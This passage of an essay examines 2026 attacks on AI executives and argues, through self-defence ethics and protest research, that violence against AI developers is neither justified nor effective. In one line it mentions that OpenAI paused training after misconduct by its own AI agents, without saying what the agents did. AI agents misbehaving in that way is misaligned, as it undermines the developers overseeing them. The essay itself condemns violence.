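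McCabe found no organisation behind the attacks, no link between the attackers and no campaign of individuals inspiring one another. The attacks came within four days of each other, and two dates picked at random from a year are that close only about 2% of the time. But the accused had probably planned his journey before he could have heard about the Indianapolis shooting, since Maxwell's account of the police records suggests that he had checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April, the day it happened. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* likewise treats two incidents as too few to establish a unified movement.

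Other cases are harder to count as attacks on AI developers. AlterNet, citing The Guardian, mentions an Instagram influencer whom Italian police arrested over alleged plans for anti-technology attacks, and two people who attacked a mosque in San Diego and listed AI-generated content among their grievances. The Italian case is an accusation about a plan, and the victims in San Diego were Muslims, not AI developers. White supremacists in Michigan and Texas have also put antisemitic slogans on banners and stickers opposing data centres. Extremists who already have a cause can add AI to their complaints without caring much about it.

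McCabe would change his assessment if attackers began to coordinate or copy each other's methods, or if extremist groups openly endorsed violence. He would also worry if more people came to believe that protests and elections cannot stop AI. He gives the example of the African National Congress, some of whose members took up sabotage in 1961, after police fired on protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the organisation.

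The comparison fits AI's critics poorly, because they can vote, march and stand for office. Those who oppose a data centre can defeat it at a council meeting, and several have, but those who fear extinction have no comparable vote on whether a company trains its next model. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Leiden, expects more people to turn to violence if companies and governments ignore demands for accountability and democratic control. This is plausible, though two attacks are very little to base a forecast on.

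### Two attacks beside a large peaceful opposition

About seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data centre near their home, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. Opponents can act on this by ordinary means. In the same month as the attacks, after its council had approved a data centre, a town of 12,000 people near St. Louis voted out every council member who was up for re-election. In Scotland, where companies plan at least 21 data centres, a rural conservation charity's list of supporters grew from 400 to 4,000.

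Data Center Watch, a research project, tracks local opposition to data centres in the United States. Its first report, which covered May 2024 to March 2025, counted 142 activist groups in 24 states and $64 billion of projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition. An editor's note to Boguslaw's *Kein Wunder*, a German version of his report for Wired, gives larger numbers: hundreds of groups in 42 states, and $156 billion of projects blocked or delayed in 2025 alone. The note cites no source, so these numbers are less reliable. By either count, opponents of data centres have had far more effect through planning meetings and elections than anyone has had through shootings or firebombings.

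The two attacks are also too few to show a trend. If attacks happened independently and averaged two a year, the chance of a year with none would be about 14%, as would the chance of a year with four or more. Neither a quiet 2027 nor one with four attacks would therefore prove that the danger had changed. The rarity of attacks is little comfort to Altman and Gibson, because one person is enough to kill someone. Their need for protection depends on the threats to them, and the police can learn very little about that from the size of the peaceful movement.

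Some police forces appear to be confusing protest with threats and attacks. Boguslaw describes more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports in which federal and local agencies treat "anti-tech extremism" as a new threat. Tom's Hardware notes that the agencies seem to group different ideologies, worries and even online trolling under this label. According to Wired, police in six states have removed or arrested critics of data centres at public meetings, including one who had not yet spoken.

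## Whether the danger could justify violence

Police who file critics of data centres under "anti-tech extremism" seem to assume that a strong enough fear of AI leads to violence. Some opponents of AI safety assume the same and turn it into an accusation of bad faith. Call their argument the *consistency charge*. It has four steps:

1. You believe that AI developers will probably kill everyone.
2. People may use force, even deadly force, to defend the innocent from someone who would kill them.
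3. You must therefore think that violence against AI developers is justified.
4. If you condemn the violence, you don't mean what you say about the danger.

A person who stops at the third step has a reason to attack someone, while a person who goes on to the fourth has a reason to ignore the warnings. Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, written after the attack on Altman's home, collects examples of the second kind. One person wrote that hurting Altman was either insane or sensible and that campaigners had to choose. Another called them cowards for refusing to be violent. Like the people who taunt campaigners, the accused in the San Francisco case allegedly treats violence as proof of sincerity, according to a passage from the criminal complaint relayed in a reader's comment under Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026).

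The fourth step is false as a claim about psychology. Millions of people believe that abortion kills a child, and hardly any of them attack clinics. In 1945 many people expected nuclear weapons to spread and eventually be used. They responded by building a system of treaties and inspections and, as Yudkowsky points out, didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove how worried they were.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two either. One commenter in the discussion *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it* replies that the inference needs several other premises. Someone would have to show, among other things, that the target has lost the right not to be attacked, that the attack would avert the danger, and that nothing less harmful would avert it. These are roughly the conditions that philosophers and lawyers place on defensive force, and they apply however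 large the danger is.

### Who is liable to defensive force

A person is *liable* to a harm if inflicting it on them would not violate their rights. Someone who tries to murder a rival out of jealousy is liable to be killed if the rival has no other way to survive. Philosophers disagree about less obvious cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021, revised September 2026) sets out four main views.

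| View | A person is liable if | Careful driver whose car goes out of control | Person whom the wind blows down a well onto someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability (Ferzan) | They are to blame for an unjust threat | No | No |
| Causation (Thomson) | They will violate someone's right not to be killed unless stopped | Yes | Yes |
| Responsibility (McMahan, Otsuka) | They are morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if blameless | Yes, according to McMahan | No |
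| Moral status (Quong) | They treat the victim as lacking a right that the victim has | No | No |

A developer who honestly expects to build a safe system is much more like the careful driver than the jealous murderer. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to be killed because she chose an activity she knew could kill and her car is in fact about to hit someone. A philosopher can stipulate the second condition in a thought experiment, but nobody can simply assume that AI is about to cause a catastrophe, because experts disagree so widely about the probability. A driver whose car is still under control is not liable to be killed, although she is taking the same kind of risk.

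Another of McMahan's cases fits the attacker better than the developer. A homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from prison. When the murderer's innocent twin rings her doorbell, she mistakes him for the murderer and aims a shotgun at him. Her mistake is reasonable, but McMahan holds that she poses an unjust threat and that the twin may defend himself against her. Someone who attacks a developer over a danger that turns out not to exist is in the homeowner's position, however sincere they are, and usually has much weaker evidence than she did.

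Executives who continue their work while saying it has a substantial chance of killing everyone are harder to compare to a careful driver. On several of these views, they would be at fault. But liability removes only one objection to harming a person, and an attack on AI developers most clearly fails the remaining conditions.

Liability is also hard to limit once people assign it to everyone who contributes to a threat. An AI company depends on chip makers, investors, power suppliers and paying subscribers. Cécile Fabre and McMahan have argued that most civilians in a war contribute too little to be liable to be killed. Anyone who rejects that limit for AI has to explain why subscribers are not also legitimate targets, and an argument that would put millions of ordinary people in danger is probably wrong.

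The residents, neighbours and guards near an attack are not liable to be harmed. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, argues that a victim should break an attacker's arm rather than cause a bystander a smaller injury as a side effect. Someone who sets fire to a house or shoots at its front door cannot limit the harm to one person.

### Whether the threat is imminent

*Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) summarises the legal doctrine as allowing people to use force if they reasonably believe it is necessary to protect against an imminent and unlawful attack. The article argues for dropping the imminence requirement. Suppose a kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill her in a week, and her only chance to overpower him is today. If the law made her wait until he was about to attack, she would die for no good reason.

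Ferzan (2004), in *Defending Imminence*, argues for keeping the imminence requirement. She holds that self-defence is a limited right to respond to aggression, and that imminence separates aggression from a merely potential threat. Bakircioglu, in *The Right to Self-Defence in National and International Law*, reaches the same conclusion for a political reason, that private people may resort to force only where no institution can protect them. The captive meets that standard because she can't call the police. People who fear superintelligence can call their representatives, go to court or, like Coxon, resign and speak to the press.

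Someone worried about extinction might reply that their position is close to the captive's. If a superintelligent system could hide its aims until nobody could stop it, the last chance to act might come well before any visible attack. This is a fair point about when to pass laws, and it's why campaigners want limits in place early. It supports private force much less, because the attacker would need to know that this was the last chance and that no one else would use it. In the autumn of 2026, Congress had a bill before it, two governments were talking, and the leading companies had been pausing some of their own training.

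Steinhoff argues in *Self-Defense and Imminence* that force against a threat that is not imminent can sometimes be justified, but as an emergency measure and not as self-defence. The person who uses it is then on "a shorter leash", and so still has to show that force is necessary.

None of these writers says exactly how probable a threat must be. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, complained that almost nobody in a huge literature had addressed the question, although all self-defence comes before the act it is meant to prevent. The encyclopedia describes a growing body of work on uncertainty since then. The missing threshold matters here because the consistency charge relies on the word "probably". The homeowner was acting on a news report and a face at the door, but someone who attacks a developer is acting on a forecast about a machine that doesn't exist yet, and experts who have read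 the same arguments disagree with that forecast.

### Why an attack would not avert the danger

In an abstract for the *Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium*, Frowe describes an account on which force must have some chance of stopping the threat to count as defensive, but can count even when a gentler option exists. In one of her cases, a poisoner's victim has already swallowed a fatal dose, and there is no antidote. On her account, the victim cannot defend himself by killing the poisoner, because he will die anyway.

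An attack on an AI executive fails this condition because developers are replaceable. Yudkowsky argues that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would replace him, and if Google ended its AI research, the researchers would join other companies. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it had planned to buy. If one researcher failed to make a discovery, another would make it a few months later.

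In the encyclopedia's example, a man holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water. It takes 100 litres to drown the victim, so the victim would still drown if ten of the helpers went home. Philosophers usually add that stopping one helper would somehow let the victim escape, and many people then think that stopping the helper would be permissible. Nobody has given a reason to think AI development works that way. Companies in several countries have the people, chips and money to continue, and after an attack they would do so under heavier guard and probably in greater secrecy.

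Yudkowsky may overstate his case when he suggests that violence would achieve nothing. One of his readers objects that "doesn't help" and "helps less than peaceful methods" are different claims, and an attack could conceivably disrupt a single company for a while. But violence still fails the *necessity* condition if it helps less than peaceful methods. A defender has to compare how likely each available means is to work, how much harm it does, and to whom. In the encyclopedia's example, killing an attacker may be necessary if it has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has only a 10% chance. With AI, the less harmful option also has the better chance of working, because a law or treaty that binds every developer could prevent the catastrophe, while removing one developer could not.

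Another reader asks Yudkowsky, "And when the Law refuses to act?", pointing to the money that technology companies spend on lobbying. The question is fair, since lawful means can be available and still fail. But their failure wouldn't mean that an attack could prevent extinction. Most people outside the United States and China also have no vote on what the leading companies do, which weakens the claim that anyone who objects can vote for a change. They can still press their own governments, which a treaty would need anyway.

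An attacker might instead aim to frighten other AI developers rather than to remove one person. This would be terrorism in the ordinary sense, and it needs more justification than defence does. McMahan suggests that a person who poses a threat may be liable to a certain harm when it stops the threat, but only to a smaller harm when someone uses them as a means. Hurting one executive to frighten others clearly uses that person as a means. Intimidation doesn't seem to work, either. The training pauses that OpenAI made later in 2026 followed the misconduct of its own agents, not the attack on its chief executive.

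Philosophers sometimes defend violence that has no hope of success. If a gang surrounds a man and is certain to kill him, many people feel that he may shoot back even though it won't save him. Daniel Statman's explanation is that the man is defending his honour, and Edmund Flanigan's is that he is protesting against the wrong. Neither explanation fits attacks on AI developers well. The surrounded man has no other way to protest, and shooting back makes nobody else worse off. But people who fear AI can protest in many other ways, and an attack could reduce everyone's chances of survival.

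### Large stakes and proportionality

*Proportionality* requires that a defensive act not do excessive harm relative to the good it achieves. An attack on AI developers seems at first to meet this condition more easily than the others, since almost any harm seems small compared with eight billion deaths.

The expected benefit of an attack is the reduction it makes in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the lives at stake, not the total number of lives at stake. If the attack doesn't change the probability, its expected benefit is zero. If it raises the probability by even a hundredth of a percentage point, with eight billion lives at stake, the expected loss is 800,000 lives. The more lives are at stake, the greater the expected loss from an attack that raises the probability.

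Attacking AI developers could make the danger worse in several ways. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that fear of attack would, for decades, drive cautious people out of AI research and leave it to those who enjoy risk. *You Can't Trust Violence*, an essay by a safety advocate who had earlier warned AI companies about a possible attacker, expects that attacks would lead governments to treat AI as a security matter, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. An attack on the most careful company could also leave a less careful one in the lead. An attacker might dispute any of these predictions, but he would have to be confident that some benefit outweighed all of these harms together, and it's hard to see what that benefit would be.

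### Defending people who have not asked for it

Anyone who attacks a developer "for humanity" also claims to act on behalf of people he has never consulted. Several philosophers think a third party must not defend someone who validly refuses to be defended. Most of the prominent people who believe in the danger have publicly and repeatedly refused such defense.

In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a drunken father is beating his five adult children, and four of them refuse help. A neighbour may still step in for the fifth. But on Jonathan Parry's version of the consent requirement, the neighbour can't count the benefit to the four who refused when weighing whether stepping in is justified. So if a rescue would kill a bystander, and saving fewer than five people wouldn't justify that death, the rescuer needs all five to consent, or at least none of them to validly refuse.

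An attacker who might hurt a neighbour or a guard can't count all eight billion people as beneficiaries, because he has to leave out everyone who doesn't want to be protected this way. AI companies face a similar objection when they impose a risk of extinction without asking anyone, and a person who makes that objection can't easily justify ignoring it when it applies to him.

### One mistaken person in a thousand

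Even if violence were justified in some extreme situation, people would have to recognise that situation correctly, and each of them can make a mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. If the step is a bad idea, and each of N people has an independent probability p of wrongly thinking it a good one, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

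1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose 1,000 people are worried enough about AI to consider an attack, and each has a 0.5% chance of wrongly judging one to be warranted. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%, so an attack is almost certain even though each person is unlikely to err. If better arguments cut the individual error rate to 0.05%, the chance falls to 39%.

Real errors are not independent, because people who read the same forums tend to make the same mistakes. This makes it more likely both that nobody goes wrong and that several people go wrong together. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that under a rule of "attack if you are convinced", the person who misjudges the situation most decides whether an attack happens.

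Bostrom and his co-authors call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It resembles an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. A sensible bidder lowers his bid to allow for this. In one of the paper's examples, plans are as likely to be good as bad, and everyone's estimates of their value contain random error. If only one person can act, he should go ahead whenever his estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, at least 1, which is as large as the typical error.

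Being alone in a judgement is evidence against it. If someone concludes that an attack is justified when nearly everyone with the same fears and information disagrees, they should suspect an error in their own reasoning before they suspect everyone else of cowardice. Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to laws and other shared procedures, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". People who do this can still believe, and say, that the majority is wrong.

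A rule like this has drawbacks. The paper mentions Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* draws on the paper's admission that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone defying the consensus. That is probably true of ideas, experiments and leaks. But Ellsberg gave the public information and let people decide what to do, then surrendered and stood trial. An attacker takes the decision away from everyone else, and a death can't be undone if the argument for the attack turns out to be wrong.

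The unilateralist's curse also affects AI companies. If five of them could each launch a dangerous system, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would launch is 41%. This is a good reason for rules that bind all of them, and the same reasoning counts against private attacks.

Some readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky argued mainly from effectiveness, as if he might approve of terrorism that worked. Mowshowitz thinks this is unfair. In his view, people stress that violence fails because that is the part in dispute, while nearly everyone already agrees that it is wrong. When asked directly, Yudkowsky denied the implication and linked to his older essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". It argues that people are prone to conclude that a harmful or selfish act serves the greater good, so they should keep to firm rules even when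 an exception looks justified. This is a better answer than effectiveness alone, because it still applies to someone who has convinced himself that his own attack would work.

### The same reasoning turned on safety advocates

The consistency charge also applies to people who expect superintelligence to cure disease. Someone who believes that superintelligence would soon prevent most deaths could say that a campaigner who wins a one-year delay is responsible for tens of millions of them. If strong belief and large stakes justified violence, this person would be justified in attacking safety researchers. Mowshowitz reports that some supporters of faster development have threatened or called for violence against critics on the ground that anyone who delays AI is a murderer. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, said in April that an investor had called for violence against him.

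The two cases differ in that a developer whose system killed everyone would have caused the deaths, while a campaigner would at most have blocked a rescue, and many philosophers think that causing harm is worse. But the difference is too small to help the attacker's argument. The encyclopedia treats a person who maliciously blocks someone's escape from a fire as plausibly liable to defensive force, and an enthusiast could describe campaigners the same way.

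A would-be attacker can still insist that the two cases are not symmetrical, because his belief is true and the enthusiast's is false. But the enthusiast will say the same, and neither can prove it in a way the other accepts. A rule that permits violence by whoever is sure of being right permits it for both sides, and they would attack each other long before anyone found out who was right about AI.

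### Private violence and enforcement by states

Yudkowsky does want governments to back a ban with force. In a March 2023 article for Time magazine, he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs. Opponents have cited the article ever since as evidence that he favours violence, often misquoting it as a call for "bombing data centres".

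Yudkowsky's later essay distinguishes lawful force from private violence. In a well-run state, force comes from a short list of known sources, under rules that people can learn, so they can predict and avoid it. A person who pays their taxes knows that nobody will shoot them over taxes. A firebomb at four in the morning follows no rule that its target could have obeyed. He writes that he wants Altman to fear no force except the law's, "nor fire in the night". He adds that lawful force could succeed where a private attack can't, because a treaty would cover every data centre and a strike would be needed only against a country that defied it.

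Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, goes further, saying that proposing a strictly enforced treaty isn't a call for violence because there would be no violence unless somebody broke the treaty. But enforcement could mean an airstrike, which is violence and could kill technicians and cleaners who had no say in building the data centre. The stronger defence of such a treaty is that governments would decide on a strike publicly, after warnings, and would answer for it afterwards.

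A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objects that states and predictable rules don't always go together. Some governments are arbitrary, and when the English Parliament fought Charles I, the rebels had the better claim to be upholding the law. This objection does limit the argument, and Ferzan, in *Self-Defense and the State*, likewise treats self-defence as a moral right that people have before any state grants it. But neither point justifies an attack by one person in San Francisco who, unlike Parliament, isn't an institution with rules and has no claim to represent people.

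The conditions on defensive force also apply to states. Ferzan defended the imminence requirement partly because rejecting it could have excused the American invasion of Iraq, which the government claimed was a response to a future threat. A country that builds a data centre has not attacked anyone. A strike on it would be easier to defend if it had signed the treaty and agreed to the penalties. If it had never signed, the states that ordered the strike would need some further authority, such as a decision of the UN Security Council. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, objects that Yudkowsky would risk a real nuclear war to prevent a theoretical catastrophe. The strength of that objection depends on the probability of catastrophe, which a government would have to judge during a crisis.

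Yudkowsky complained that critics had invented a quotation about "nuking" data centres, but a reader then produced an old interview in which he had imagined the United States and China backing a treaty with nuclear weapons. He answered that he had been speaking off the cuff, withdrew the example and apologised. His critics had more basis for their claim than he remembered, but they were still wrong to present a proposal for enforcement by governments as encouragement of violence by individuals.

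His co-author Soares has replied more briefly to people who call any talk of extinction an incitement to violence: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." People can accept this point even if they reject the treaty, the airstrikes and the estimate of the danger.

### Malm's case for sabotage

Most of the arguments so far concern attacks on people. Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, makes the best-known recent case for destroying *property* in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), a book about climate change. He rules out harming people. His argument, adapted to AI, would go like this:

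- Campaigners have asked politely for years, and the companies have kept building.
- Movements that people now remember as peaceful, such as the one for women's suffrage in Britain, also destroyed property.
- Machines have no right to life. If a machine is going to kill people, damaging it is more like breaking a car window to free a trapped child than like assault.
- Damage makes investors nervous, so it can slow construction well beyond the site itself.

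The third point has some force. Breaking a camera is a far less serious wrong than shooting at a house, and calling both "terrorism" makes it harder to explain what is so bad about the shooting. Malm accepts that destroying property is violence, but thinks it differs in kind from violence against people.

*You Can't Trust Violence* gives three reasons to reject attacks on property too. The public will see such attacks as violent whatever activists call them. They can escalate, because owners and guards may use force to protect property. And they can hurt people, since an arsonist can't be sure a building is empty. Unlike pipelines, data centres may also run services for hospitals and emergency lines, and a saboteur can't see or warn the people who rely on them.

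Malm's argument also depends on small successes doing some good, which is true of climate change but not of AI. Each coal-fired power station that closes means less carbon dioxide in the air. Yudkowsky argues that stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, and would at best postpone the same outcome slightly. A reader could accept everything Malm says about pipelines and still see no point in damaging a data centre when the customer can rent another.

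The comparison with the suffragettes fails for a separate reason, which is that they could not vote and American opponents of AI can. How sabotage affects a movement's support is an empirical question, but sabotage can be morally justified only if lawful routes to change are closed. So far those routes are open, though slow and uncertain.

### Where civil disobedience stands

Refusing violence doesn't commit anyone to obeying every law. John Rawls argues in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who practise civil disobedience aim to change a law or policy by appealing to the majority's sense of justice, and that they show respect for law in general by accepting the punishment. He thinks civil disobedience is justified in a reasonably just society when the injustice is serious and clear, normal appeals have failed, and the number of groups doing it doesn't undermine the law itself.

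Rawls's requirement that an injustice be "clear" is hard for AI protesters to meet. He had in mind violations that anyone can see, such as denying people the vote, and was more doubtful about policies whose injustice depends on complicated evidence. Judging the probability of an AI catastrophe requires very complicated evidence. Protesters would have a stronger case if they based it on consent, because people can see that a few companies are taking a risk with everybody's lives even if they disagree about how big the risk is.

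Martin Luther King, in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" (1963), describes four stages of a non-violent campaign: establishing the facts, negotiating, preparing oneself to accept blows and jail without retaliating, and only then direct action. He wanted to create enough tension that the other side would have to negotiate, and he insisted that people break an unjust law openly and accept the penalty. The order of the stages also applies to protests against AI developers, though part of his argument doesn't, since he was writing about laws made by legislatures that Black citizens of Alabama had been prevented from electing. The hunger strikers outside Anthropic followed something like this order when they tried to get an answer while putting only themselves at risk.

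The Stop AI blockade of OpenAI meets most of these standards, since the protesters harmed nobody and waited for the police, and Kaufmyn accepted her punishment. The law against trespass isn't unjust, but Rawls allows people to break one law to protest against something else. The blockade falls short because the protesters chained the door, which put people inside at risk without their consent. Sitting in front of the door would have made the same appeal to the public without that risk.

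Protests of this kind also refute the claim that only violence can show sincerity. Kaufmyn went to jail, others went without food for weeks, and O'Callahan gave up his job at Google. Each of them made a personal sacrifice for the belief, and if it turns out to be wrong, their protests will not have killed anyone else.

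## What violence and disruption do to a cause

Malm's case for sabotage depends partly on the factual claim that movements get further when some members destroy property. Some activists think the same about blockades, and after the attack on Altman's home, a few people online thought it about firebombs. Researchers have tested such claims by studying rebellions, terrorist groups, an American election and several thousand people who read about invented protests. None of this research was about AI, so judging whether a result applies to AI requires knowing how it came about.

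The findings also depend on what the researchers measured. A protest can draw attention to a cause but reduce support for the protesters. It can also make voters more sympathetic without leading lawmakers to act.

### Rebellions and terrorist groups

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) is the best-known comparison of violent and peaceful methods. It covers major campaigns between 1900 and 2006 (323 in total, according to the Harvard Gazette, 2019), and found that 53% of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. It attributes the difference mainly to participation. Far more people will join a march or a strike than an armed group, and a large, varied movement can more easily win over officials, soldiers and businesses on the other side.

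The main weakness of this comparison is that campaigns do not choose their methods at random. People who face an especially brutal government may take up arms because peaceful protest has already failed, and their low success rate would then partly reflect how hard their task was. Critics also point out that many of the "non-violent" campaigns included riots or stone-throwing. Both kinds of campaign have also become less likely to succeed. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of non-violent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, compared with about 8% of violent ones.

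All these campaigns tried to overthrow a government or free a territory. People who want a slowdown are asking for a law, mostly from governments they can vote out, so the 53% is not an estimate of their chance of success.

Terrorist groups do much worse. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. Together, they achieved three of their 42 policy objectives (7%). Abrahms found that the choice of target mattered more than the kind of demand, and that groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers systematically failed. He argues that people who see attackers killing civilians conclude that the attackers want to destroy their society, whatever the stated demand, and so see no point in making concessions.

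The State Department's list is a poor sample, because a group that has won and become a government is unlikely to be on it. Groups that turn to terrorism may also have demands that nobody would grant, whatever tactics they used. Experts have changed their minds before. According to Abrahms (2012), most political scientists around the turn of the century thought terrorism often led to major concessions, but several later studies concluded the opposite.

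Rose and Murphy replied to the 2006 article with a case study of the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. Three days after the bombings, Spanish voters elected the opposition, which then withdrew Spain's troops from Iraq. This is probably the best example of a terrorist attack on civilians that got what the attackers wanted. But the opposition had promised the withdrawal before the attack, and most Spaniards already opposed the war. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so if the Spanish case is a parallel, it is also a reason to expect that an election could slow AI development without violence.

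### Riots, marches and the election of 1968

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied a setting closer to American AI politics, because the protesters needed support from voters who were not protesting. He compared presidential voting between 1964 and 1972 in US counties with and without Black-led protests within 100 miles in the two years before the election. He counted a protest as violent if protesters started violence, and as non-violent if only the police or white bystanders did.

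Counties near violent protests might have been drifting towards the Republicans for other reasons, so Wasow used rainfall to account for this. Riots broke out in many cities after the murder of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, but they were less likely where it rained, because rain keeps people indoors. Rain in April should not itself affect how people vote in November. If mostly white counties in dry areas moved towards the Republicans more than similar counties in wet areas, the riots are therefore the likely reason.

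| Comparison | Change in the Democratic share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Near a non-violent protest, 1964–72 | Up 1.6 to 2.5 points |
| Near a violent protest, 1964–72 | Down 2.2 to 5.4 points |
| Near a violent protest in April 1968, ordinary comparison | Down 1.6 to 1.8 points |
| Near a violent protest in April 1968, using rainfall that week | Down 5.6 to 7.9 points |
| Rainfall earlier or later in April 1968, when there were few protests | No detectable change |

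The last row is a check on the method. If rainy counties simply differed from dry ones, rain at other times in April should also have predicted the vote, but it did not.

Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April riots, assuming the riots had cost the Democrats about two points in nearby counties. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

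Newspaper coverage probably accounts for much of the effect, since few voters saw a protest themselves. Violence by protesters brought more and longer articles in the New York Times and placed them closer to the front page, so an activist who counted headlines would have judged the riots a success. But those articles focused on the violence rather than on rights. In a sample of 500 protests, "march" was about two and a half times as common in coverage of the non-violent ones, and "shot" was about three times as common in coverage of the violent ones. When police attacked peaceful marchers, reporters still wrote mostly about rights.

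The evidence is strong for a study of this kind, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The estimates based on rainfall are three to five times as large as the ordinary ones. Storms also cover whole regions, so the method effectively compares a small number of wet and dry areas in a single week.

Other protests had different effects. Wasow cites research finding that a Los Angeles riot brought out voters who supported more spending on schools. The non-violent Poor People's Campaign of 1968 had no measurable effect on average on that year's congressional elections, and was associated with fewer Democratic votes in the South. Ryan Enos, who worked on the Los Angeles study, warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the 1968 result to the present, because racial tension at the time was near its peak for the century and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones.

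The difference in scale matters even more for AI. Wasow's results come from a period in which more than 750 protests turned violent, and he accepts that fewer violent protests might have had a different effect or none. Two attacks on AI developers in one month of 2026 are unlikely to swing an election.

### What people think of those who block roads

Most direct action against AI companies has been disruptive, not violent, and the best evidence on the effects of disruption comes from experiments. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about protests by movements on the left and right, including animal rights and anti-abortion groups. Participants (3,399 in total, according to Psyciencia) were less willing to support a movement when its members blocked a highway or vandalised property than when they protested moderately.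 In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause itself.

In the last three experiments, readers thought the extreme protest was immoral and felt less emotional connection to the protesters. They then identified with the movement less, and so supported it less. This creates a dilemma for activists, because the same actions can put pressure on institutions and get people talking about an issue. PsyPost (2020) also reports the researchers' caveats that the public may see some extreme actions as justified and that activists don't always aim to win support.

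Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, raises the good objection that the experiments make everyone pay equal attention. Outside a laboratory, hardly anyone hears about a polite march, while a blockade can be on every front page. Suppose 2% of the public hear about a march and their support for the cause rises by three points. Support across the whole population then rises by 0.06 points. If 80% hear about a blockade and their support rises by only half a point, the overall rise is 0.4 points.

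But this works only if people who hear about the blockade support the cause more than if they had heard nothing. If their support falls by half a point instead, the publicity causes a loss of 0.4 points. Comparing an extreme protest with a moderate one cannot show which happens, because that requires a control group that reads about neither.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports that extreme actions, including blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure, lowered support for both the activists and climate policies such as a carbon tax. The more extreme the action, the larger the drop. But Nylund and colleagues found no loss of support for the cause in two experiments, one with 178 Australian students and one with 511 people in Britain. According to Anthropocene Magazine (2025), readers thought worse of activists who blockaded and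 spray-painted property, but not of the wider climate movement. All the experiments suggest that disruptive groups make themselves unpopular, but the results differ on whether the cause loses support too.

### How radicals can help moderates

A disruptive group might accept being unpopular if it made other groups look better. A *radical flank* is a faction with more extreme methods or demands than the rest of its movement, and the *radical flank effect* is the change it causes in support for the moderates.

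Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effect on 2,772 people in two experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants first read about either a moderate or a radical group, then about a second, moderate group that was described the same way to everyone. In the climate experiment, the radical group had damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and thrown stones and bottles at employees' cars.

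Support for the moderate climate group was 73 out of 100 among people who had first read about the stone-throwers, and 69 among people who had not. In the animal rights experiment, the moderates gained 0.24 points and the radicals lost 0.95, about four times as much. The moderate group seemed less extreme next to the radical one, so people found it easier to identify with.

The experimenters also varied the first group's demands separately from its methods. Radical demands did not increase support for the moderates in either experiment. If the same is true of AI, a call for a permanent worldwide ban wouldn't make a six-month pause look reasonable, although campaigners often assume it would.

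The design of these experiments made a contrast effect more likely, as Simpson and colleagues point out, because people read about the two groups one after the other. Someone who hears about a radical group months before a moderate one may remember only that climate activists throw stones. The later evidence is mixed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave fake newspaper articles to 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. A radical flank raised support for moderates in the first experiment but only lowered support for the radicals in the second. The preprint on extreme climate protests reports no benefit to moderates.

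In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, and to support it more.

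This is the most realistic of the studies, because the protest and the annoyance were real. But everyone in Britain could follow the same news, so the study had no unexposed group for comparison. The annual UN climate conference took place during the same fortnight and could have led people to follow climate news and notice both organisations. The survey also covered only two weeks.

### Why an attack on a person is different

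Even if throwing stones at cars makes moderates look reasonable, as these results suggest, there are good reasons to doubt that shooting at an executive would make them look more reasonable still. No experiment has tested this directly.

The contrast depends on the public seeing two separate groups. Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth have different names, members and spokespeople. A lone attacker has no organisation, so people who want to understand him look at his beliefs. They will notice that he feared extinction, as moderate groups like PauseAI do.

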